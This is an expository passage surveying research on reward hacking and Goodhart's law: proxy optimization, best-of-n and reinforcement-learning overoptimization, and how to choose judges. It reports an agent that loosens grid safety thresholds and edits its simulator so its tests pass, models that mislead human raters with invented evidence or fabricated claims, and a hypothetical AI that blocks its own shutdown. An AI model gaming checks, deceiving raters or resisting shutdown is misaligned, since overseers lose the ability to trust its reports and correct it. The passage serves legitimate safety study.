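| 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.71 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 4.60 | 3.68 | 1.78 | about 1 in a billion |
| 4.80 | 3.84 | 1.27 | 2 or 3 in a trillion |
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 | none |

Up to a score of about 3, the circle makes almost no difference. The expected V peaks near U = 3.65 and then falls. At U = 4.8, the ordinary pattern predicts a V of 3.84, but the circle allows nothing above 1.4. At the maximum itself V is only average, which is mediocre rather than catastrophic. (Errors with heavy tails can also spoil the highest scores, without any boundary.)

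Random sampling would give little warning. The circle removes only about two points in 10,000, so the correlation hardly changes. The best of a million random points would typically score about 4.2 and have an expected V of about 2.4, the same as at U = 3. Finding a point above 4.8 would take hundreds of billions of draws. An optimizer that can construct high-scoring outcomes, rather than sample them at random, could go straight to the edge.

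Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how training can lead a system along such an edge. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trying to earn as much reward as possible. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. The descriptions of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of that reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

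A walk in a fenced field works in much the same way. Suppose a woman wants to get as far north-east as possible, but her instructions are to go as far north as possible. While she is in the middle of the field, walking north also takes her towards the north-east. Then she reaches a fence that runs west-north-west. She can still get further north by following it, but each step takes her further west than north, so the same instructions now lead her away from her goal.

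Training can reach several faces of the polytope in succession, and the true reward may fall each time training changes direction. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes this less likely. Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of reward functions in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

### How much a designer would have to specify

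In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the goal a proxy needs before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. Their answer is meant to hold whether a designer writes the proxy by hand or a system learns it from data.

In the model, an outcome can be as detailed as the whole future record of a computer system. The goal gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The proxy also scores outcomes, regardless of how they came about, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by "consequentialist". The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The AI then learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

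Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a policy can do on average if it contains no information about the world or the goal. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best that people can expect if a very capable AI maximizes an objective unrelated to their goal. If a superhuman robot maximized the score a random neural network gave its camera images, it might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. The researchers have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

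A result is catastrophic in their sense if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these baselines. A catastrophe means losing almost everything if the threshold is near the primordial value, but it can mean doing slightly worse than a robot lying on the floor if the threshold is near the contemporary value.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It scores higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which prevents many shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its score but also increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this much harm, because getting even one code change accepted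 takes considerable skill.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe needs at least this much information about the goal:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(t, q).

Here t is the threshold for catastrophe, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities t and q, so it grows as the threshold rises further above the primordial value. A capable AI that tried to bring about a particular outcome would have some probability of succeeding, averaged over the worlds the designer thinks possible. The highest such probability for any outcome is p.

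A simplified case from their paper shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose that outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, that only one group will turn out to be possible, and that one outcome in 100 is safe. The designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which group will be possible. The AI will then choose the possible outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in many groups. If the top outcome must be safe in half of the groups, D is about 2.3 bits and the designer must supply at least 2,300 bits, rising to about 6,600 if it must be safe in all of them.

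For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. These numbers don't come from the theorem. If one outcome in 100 were safe and p were one in a billion, the minimum for a threshold of 0.5 would be 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a company could easily provide. The minimum would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They could be that rare when an outcome is a long and detailed record, just as hardly any random string of letters is a readable book.

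The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This isn't true of people's goals, because someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a version in which outcomes form known groups, and outcomes in the same group have the same value. The result then depends on how likely the AI is to be able to reach a group, rather than a single outcome. They argue that this may not help the designer much, since similar outcomes may tend to be possible or impossible together.

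This is the weakest step in their argument. A group as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains so many outcomes that at least one is possible in almost any world. If people's values were uniform across groups this broad, 1/p could be close to 1 instead of a billion, and the minimum would shrink accordingly. The case for a prohibitive minimum depends on how finely the goal divides outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work.

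They also prove that a limited AI can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They keep the AI close to the best uninformed policies by penalizing KL divergence from them, and they vary the proxy score's weight relative to this penalty. However few bits the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and weight makes the AI do better than the contemporary value. In a world with finitely many policies and outcomes, this requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

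The student's app behaves like this if it stops at four hours for each activity. But Goldilocks' Law shows only that a good combination exists. The designer can't use it to work out which weight to choose or how large the benefit will be, and too much weight can still lead to catastrophe. Karwowski and colleagues derived a cautious rule that stops training early, based on an upper limit for the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

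### A fixed objective and a perfect optimizer

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) rejects the assumption that an AI should have a fixed objective. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from people's choices, commands and requests. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. It also tends to leave alone the things whose value it does not know, which optimizing a fixed proxy could push to extremes. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continual learning about human preferences as a remedy, but their theorems do not apply to it.

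However, uncertainty helps only while the machine can still learn. Russell notes that a machine that can get no more evidence about the objective is in effect pursuing one definite objective, the average of the possibilities. Suppose the student's app treats it as equally likely that friends matter fully and that they don't matter at all, and can never find out which is true. It will act as if friends had half their proper weight and leave 2.4 hours for them. The maximum test applies to this average objective as it does to any other.

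Developers can also score actions instead of outcomes, as when they train an AI to imitate people. The highest-scoring behaviour is then to act as a person would, which is seldom strange. But imitation is of limited use for problems that people don't know how to solve. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer, where a designer can reward the cure without knowing how to achieve it. Rewarding outcomes makes unforeseen methods possible, both good and bad.

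*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, argues that Russell's observation about extreme values rests on a second main assumption, that the AI knows exactly what its policies would lead to. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might hold back from irreversible steps in case there was physics or a rival it did not know about. It would study the universe first. The essay still predicts that the AI would eventually cover the world in paperclips.

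Commenters replied that caution could itself lead to extremes. The AI might use a good part of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope and prevent anyone from shutting it down in the meantime. This is a good answer to the general argument, because knowledge and security also compete for resources with whatever the objective omits. It is a weaker answer for an AI with a small task and little time, because building a giant telescope would waste effort.

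Today's systems also differ from the model in that developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimize an objective over outcomes while it is in use, although it might behave as if it did. They write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This claim is about what would happen if a sufficiently capable agent maximized the objective, and they leave open when a frozen system trained on it would be safe.

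## Searching for high scores and judging what is found

Running the maximum test as an experiment requires a way to search for outputs with high proxy scores and a judge to stand in for the goal. A weak search may never get near the proxy's maximum, and with a poor judge, bad outputs found there will go unnoticed.

### Drawing many replies and keeping the best

Best-of-n is the simplest search:

1. Give a language model a prompt.
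2. Draw n replies at random.
3. Score each reply with the proxy.
4. Keep the reply with the highest score.

The model never changes, and with n = 1 it behaves as usual. The experimenter raises n to optimize harder for the proxy.

The KL divergence, K, measures how far this selection moves the replies from the model's ordinary ones. OpenAI explains it with a simpler rule. If someone keeps only replies from some chosen set, K is minus the logarithm of the chance that an ordinary reply belongs to it. Keeping the top 1 per cent therefore gives K = ln 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-n is rather like keeping the top 1/n of replies, so one might guess that K = ln n. The usual formula is slightly lower:

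K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula for K, let u be the share of ordinary replies that score below a given reply. For an ordinary reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, u has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. K is the average logarithm of this density over the winning replies, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

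K is 5.9 for n = 1,000, 8.0 for n = 8,192 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 replies to 60,000 raises K by only about 4, and reaching K = 20 would take about 1.3 billion replies per prompt.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the true K never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula fails here because the same answers keep coming up. If no reply has a probability above δ, the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, that limit is about 0.002 if every reply is rarer than one in a billion, as long replies often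 are. The formula is therefore unreliable for experiments that ask for one-word answers.

### Reusing one pool of replies

*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web, gives an estimator for how good the winners are at a given n. The experimenter draws one pool of N replies, considers every possible subset of size n, and averages the value of the subsets' winners. This wastes far fewer replies than drawing n new ones, judging the winner and repeating this many times. At n = 1,000, a hundred repetitions of that method would take 100,000 replies, and none of them would help with n = 500.

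We can calculate the estimate for each n without listing the subsets, by counting how many subsets of n replies each reply tops on proxy score. Suppose a pool holds four replies, ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and a judge gives them values (V) of 1, 5, 6 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, the top reply has the higher proxy score in three, the next in two, the third in one and the lowest in none. The estimate for n = 2 is therefore (3 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 5)/6, or about 3.8. The estimates for the other sizes are 3.5 for n = 1, 3.0 for n = 3 and 2.0 for n = 4, so V rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

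In general, the reply ranked i from the bottom gets the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the subsets that this reply wins, since its n − 1 companions must all come from the i − 1 replies below it. The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many pools it would average out at the true value for best-of-n.

The estimate can still be noisy. The top reply gets a weight of n/N, so at n = N the whole estimate depends on a single reply. Drawing a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest and averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

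The weights also reduce the judge's work. In a pool of 1,000 replies with n = 100, the winner is one of the top 50 in more than 99 per cent of subsets, so the judge can skip the other 950 with little loss.

### Training against the proxy

Reinforcement learning can search much further than best-of-n because each step starts where the last one ended. The optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, draws new replies from the adjusted model and repeats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that K grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing penalized it. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning typically reached a K of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 replies per prompt to reach the same K.

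But equal values of K do not mean equal pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model raise K without affecting either the proxy score or the goal, while a small, well-chosen change could alter its behaviour greatly. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more K than best-of-n to make the same progress. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the goal against the proxy score, which is a better scale than K for comparing search methods.

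The two methods also find different things. Best-of-n can return only replies that the unchanged model produces. Suppose one reply in a trillion exploits some flaw in the proxy. Best-of-60,000 would have about one chance in 17 million of finding it on a given prompt. Reinforcement learning might reach such a reply in stages if replies that partly exploit the flaw also score well.

A developer can also revise the instructions that a model receives with every task, without changing its parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working product in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at this did not change.

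### Scoring every possible answer

When there are few enough possible answers, researchers can score them all instead of using an optimizer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten publicly available reward models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every one-token answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, and it can be a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code.

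The search finds the true maximum for one-token answers. One model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and another from the same developer gave its highest to "freedom". Both are reasonable answers. An odder word near the top of the first list was "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The bottoms of the lists looked worse. One model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mainly to fragments of code, but both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups.

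Christian and colleagues then scored several thousand things, people and concepts that volunteers on a website had ranked against each other. For five of the models, the highest-scoring item was "Unconditional love". For one it was "Sports bra", and for another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The last two models were among the top 20 on a public leaderboard of reward models, so models that performed well on average still gave their highest scores to strange items.

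Complete searches soon become impossible as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 17 quadrillion three-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a heuristic search that starts from some text and keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. For the model that gave "LOVE" 4.6 points, the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4. It was made up of asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop. Many of the longer results were ungrammatical, and emojis were common.

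### The highest score that exists and the highest that a search reaches

The absolute maximum is the highest proxy score that any possible output would get. The reachable maximum is the highest score that a particular optimizer finds with a particular budget. Wahi makes a similar distinction between what a method can represent and what an optimizer discovers. A typical language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of tokens, so it could in principle produce almost any output, but a given output may never appear in practice.

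Scoring every one-token answer finds the maximum for answers of that length. A heuristic search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so the best three-token answer scores at least 9.4 and may score much more.

Best-of-n sampling estimates a reachable maximum. Its result applies directly to a product that picks the best of n replies in the same way, but is weak evidence about heavier optimization. A reinforcement learning run shows what one training process reached from one starting point, and a longer run or different settings might reach a higher score.

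A bad output found by heuristic search proves that the proxy has a flaw, but not that training would exploit it. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, since developers often penalize KL divergence during training and it is unclear how that would interact with what they found. Finding no bad outputs at best-of-1,000 does not show that the proxy is free of flaws, because the search covers only what a model produces about once in every thousand replies.

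### Why the search needs a separate judge

A record of proxy scores cannot show whether the goal is rising too. In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small neural network learned from an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall. The same training record was compatible with several histories of correctness, so analyzing that record alone could not have revealed the decline.

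There are four common kinds of judge:

| Judge | Cost of one judgement | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Minutes of paid time | Approving fluent errors; missing what they have no time to check |
| Exact checker (known answer, hidden tests) | Almost nothing once the answer or tests exist | Passing wrong outputs that the tests don't cover |
| Larger reward model | A little computing | Departing from what people want in ways nobody has measured |
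| Second proxy | About the same as the first proxy | Sharing the first proxy's blind spots |

The cost of judging one output varies widely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid raters $1.50 to $3 to judge one answer about a story. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* roughly estimates that a leading AI model can judge one long run by a software agent for about a cent, and that a small specialized detector uses about a millionth of a dollar's worth of electricity. If an experimenter draws 1,000 replies to each of 100 prompts, judging them all would cost $200,000 at two dollars each or $1,000 at a cent each. Judging only the top 50 for each prompt would cost $10,000 or $50.

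### Exact checkers

An exact checker is the best judge where one exists. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task around access rules, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features that led to it. Because there were only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

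The proxy checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra ones did not lower the score. During training, the proxy score rose to 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three were enough. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model on the exact score instead, it reached 0.871 on average.

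They repeated the comparison in ten further runs with other models and settings. Training on the proxy gave a worse result than training on the exact score in all ten, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much for them to predict.

Few goals are this easy to check. For most software, the closest substitute for an exact checker is a set of tests that the optimizer never sees, but these tests also have gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding that the tests for 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, accept an incorrect solution. Hiding the tests stops an optimizer from tuning its outputs to them directly, but it doesn't help if the hidden tests omit the same things as the visible ones.

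### Human raters

Optimization can produce outputs that are wrong but persuasive, and human raters may then overrate them just as the proxy does. This can happen even when the goal is to satisfy people, where asking people seems the obvious way to judge outputs.

Wen and colleagues tested this with one model that answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. They trained both to score well on proxies for human approval, then paid raters to judge outputs from before and after training. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. After training, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose.

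To see whether the errors had become harder to spot, Wen and colleagues looked at cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the story task, from 47 to 70 per cent in another, and from 30 to 48 per cent for programs. Raters spent at least as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote.

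A later critique on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. The code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. As a result, the reward model could not tell whether answers were correct, and the model could not learn to answer correctly. The critics fixed these problems and reran one version of the story task, using a newer model and making some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not repeat the study with human raters. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a realistic part of their design.

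The critique is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training has this effect, but it matters less for choosing a judge. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage and a financial incentive to be right, but still approved many more wrong answers after training had optimized the answers against a proxy that couldn't check them. Anyone who runs the maximum test on a poor proxy will be asking raters to judge this kind of output.

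Newer work has similar results, although less of it measures people directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of replies with the top rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for shifting the beliefs of a "receiver". Against a stubborn receiver, the larger of two models raised its average effect from 0.37 to 0.86. On questions drawn from old court cases, the model went from inventing about one claim per game to inventing more than six.

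*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a study of three families of language models with human participants. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often than the originals, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Participants missed some of the errors, especially on difficult questions.

Experts miss errors even when nobody has optimized the errors to escape notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted mistakes and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Those who noticed a mistake often left their own ratings unchanged. If experts miss more than half of planted errors, we can't expect them to catch most errors that survive a search for high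 approval.

### Models as judges

Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people because they needed a great many judgements to measure small effects, and a model can practically score every output at every stage. They also used it to label the data for their proxies, so its scores were correct by definition within the experiment. This setup cleanly measures how a smaller proxy departs from the larger model, but it can't reveal where the larger model's scores differ from people's judgements.

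Many developers use a general language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap judge and a stronger, more expensive one against a panel of three leading models from different companies. On ordinary medical answers, the cheap judge agreed with the panel's majority 83 per cent of the time and the stronger judge 92 per cent.

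Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a model against each judge. Under the weaker judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. They looked at criteria that the judge had just started to count as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. On the ordinary answers, the panel's majority had rejected credits that made up only 10 per cent of the judge's verdicts. That figure covers all verdicts, not just new credits, but a judge's error rate on ordinary outputs is still a poor guide to its errors on optimized ones. Under the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of the new credits, with no upward trend.

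The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the cheap judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end of training.

Typical mistakes included giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting an answer with a claim it never made, and accepting an answer because it was on the right general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix was nearly the same. A better judge of the same type may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

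Changing the judge model also doesn't help with a fault in the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The panel could not expose this loss while it used the proxy's rubric.

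Asking a panel of three leading models about every criterion at every stage is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper warning sign. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns the criteria. Under the cheap judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

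### A second proxy and an empty rise

A second proxy can expose the first one's errors if its own errors are different. *WebGPT* used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. It predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64, but *WebGPT* warns that heavy enough selection would exploit its errors too. The two reward models were trained on the same kind of data, so they probably shared some errors.

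It is hard to find a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first's. Christian and colleagues found that their ten reward models agreed with one another more than with the volunteers. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between models and 0.29 between a model and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. The volunteers were not a representative sample, which could explain the gap, but so could errors that the models share. One likely source of shared errors is the language model a reward model is built from. Christian and colleagues saw signs of this, and the follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same exhaustive search to study it. Two reward models built from the same language model are therefore poor checks on each other.

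Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from a model that judged whether each answer was right without seeing the correct answer. During training, the share of answers that passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but accuracy, measured against the known answers, stayed at 20 per cent.

Judges from other families of models accepted many of the same wrong answers, and a strict ensemble of three families accepted 55 per cent of them. If each of three judges accepted 60 per cent of wrong answers and their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer only about 22 per cent of the time. Judges from different companies can evidently make the same errors. Comparison with the known answers exposed the failure at once because it did not depend on how an answer sounded.

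Accuracy was so low because Zhou had restricted the models' reasoning. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that solved 95 per cent of the problems could show a gap of at most 5 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that a model usually fails, and often nobody has a list of correct answers for those tasks.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the judge before the search begins. Use an exact checker if there is one, and otherwise a judge whose mistakes are likely to have a different source from the proxy's. Try it first on outputs of known quality, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with explanations that they had made faithful, padded or wrong on purpose. They counted how often each of their proxies preferred the worse of two explanations. The result was 21 per cent for the proxy that ignored padding, and 50 per cent, no better than a coin,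 for one that checked only the decision. Then leave the judge alone and keep its scores out of the search, because a judge that someone optimizes against becomes another proxy.

2. Log U and V for the same outputs at every level of optimization, starting with none. For best-of-n, this means a range of values of n from one large pool. For reinforcement learning, it means regular checkpoints, with K and the number of steps beside them. Keep the two scores separate, since an average of them could hide a fall in V behind a rise in U. A single measurement at the end could not distinguish a proxy that never worked from one that worked for a while and then failed.

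3. Read the highest-scoring outputs by eye, next to ordinary outputs for the same prompts. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the padded explanations were of normal length, so a word count would have missed the problem, but anyone who read the list of cited features could see it. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs are people too, and that the same persuasive errors can mislead them. Where an output makes a claim that someone can look up or a calculation that someone can redo, the reader should do so before deciding that it is good.

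## Experiments with a gold-standard reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to represent the goal while they searched for high proxy scores, and most later experiments are variations on their design.

### The original experiment

Their gold-standard model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI researchers had trained it on human preferences in earlier work. A smaller language model generated pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking the reply it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as K increased.

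One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of ten replies was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score often rises and falls like this on a single prompt, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

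### Two curves and their peaks

Let R be the average gold score, counted from zero at the start, and let d be the square root of K. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning that

R = d(α − β ln d).

They fitted α and β separately for each proxy and each of the two methods. For best-of-n, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

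They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, where K is about 6. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where K is about 10, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less rigorously, by fitting it to the results at lower values of K and comparing its predictions with the rest. This formula also cannot hold at the very start, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the formulas they tried without this fault extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

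The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, so K is 6.25 and n is about 1,400.

| n | K | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

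In this example, ten draws give 72 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Using 60,000 draws loses only a little of that maximum, and losing all of it would take an impractical 200 billion draws per prompt. Best-of-n is too weak a search to do much damage here, even though the gain predicted by the formula eventually falls without limit.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at βd. The coefficients from best-of-n do not apply here, and α = 1 with β = 0.2 would put this peak at a K of about 3,000. With α still at 1, the peak is at K = 106 if β is 0.3 and at K = 20 if β is 0.4. Because the ratio of the coefficients is in an exponent, a small error in either moves the predicted peak a long way.

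### What changes the curve

Larger proxies had higher and later peaks. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit all the proxies, and β was smaller for larger ones.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer hardly did better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score, while training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of whether model size or more data lowered the loss.

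A larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner, though the researchers had expected it to. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same K, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Penalizing K during reinforcement learning made the policy settle at a lower K but did not improve the gold score at any given K, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

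The results also depended on the search method. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

### Relabelling in rounds

A developer can also pause during training, collect new labels on the policy's current outputs, and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues did not try this, but they estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) to the gold score, and together they add

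d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score of a single round covering the same distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.8, and four rounds over the same distance would reach about 4.3. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail if the rounds are too short, because the formula is wrong near d = 0.

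In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score became negative once K passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high K. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

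Diminishing gains are consistent with the logarithm of k, but they don't test the formula closely. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. The most robust method instead pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted each time from the original policy, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the previous policy worked badly. Each round went past its peak, and the policies failed to recover. Stopping each round earlier might have tested the formula more fairly.

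### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two kinds of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

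They argue that noise that is normally distributed or confined to a small range would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The gold score did fall, so either the noise was less well behaved than that or something other than noise was involved. The argument is sound, but it relies on the observed fall in the gold score rather than on the formula.

The formula's shape is weak evidence, because many relations between proxy and goal produce it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study a gentle kind of optimization that gradually gives more weight to the high-scoring items in a fixed pool. They prove that, under mild conditions, the gain in the goal is approximately

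A√K + BK

when K is small. This is the best-of-n formula with A for α and B for −β. A is √2 times the goal's standard deviation times its correlation with the proxy. B depends partly on how the goal behaves far from the average proxy score and partly on whether the proxy scores are lopsided.

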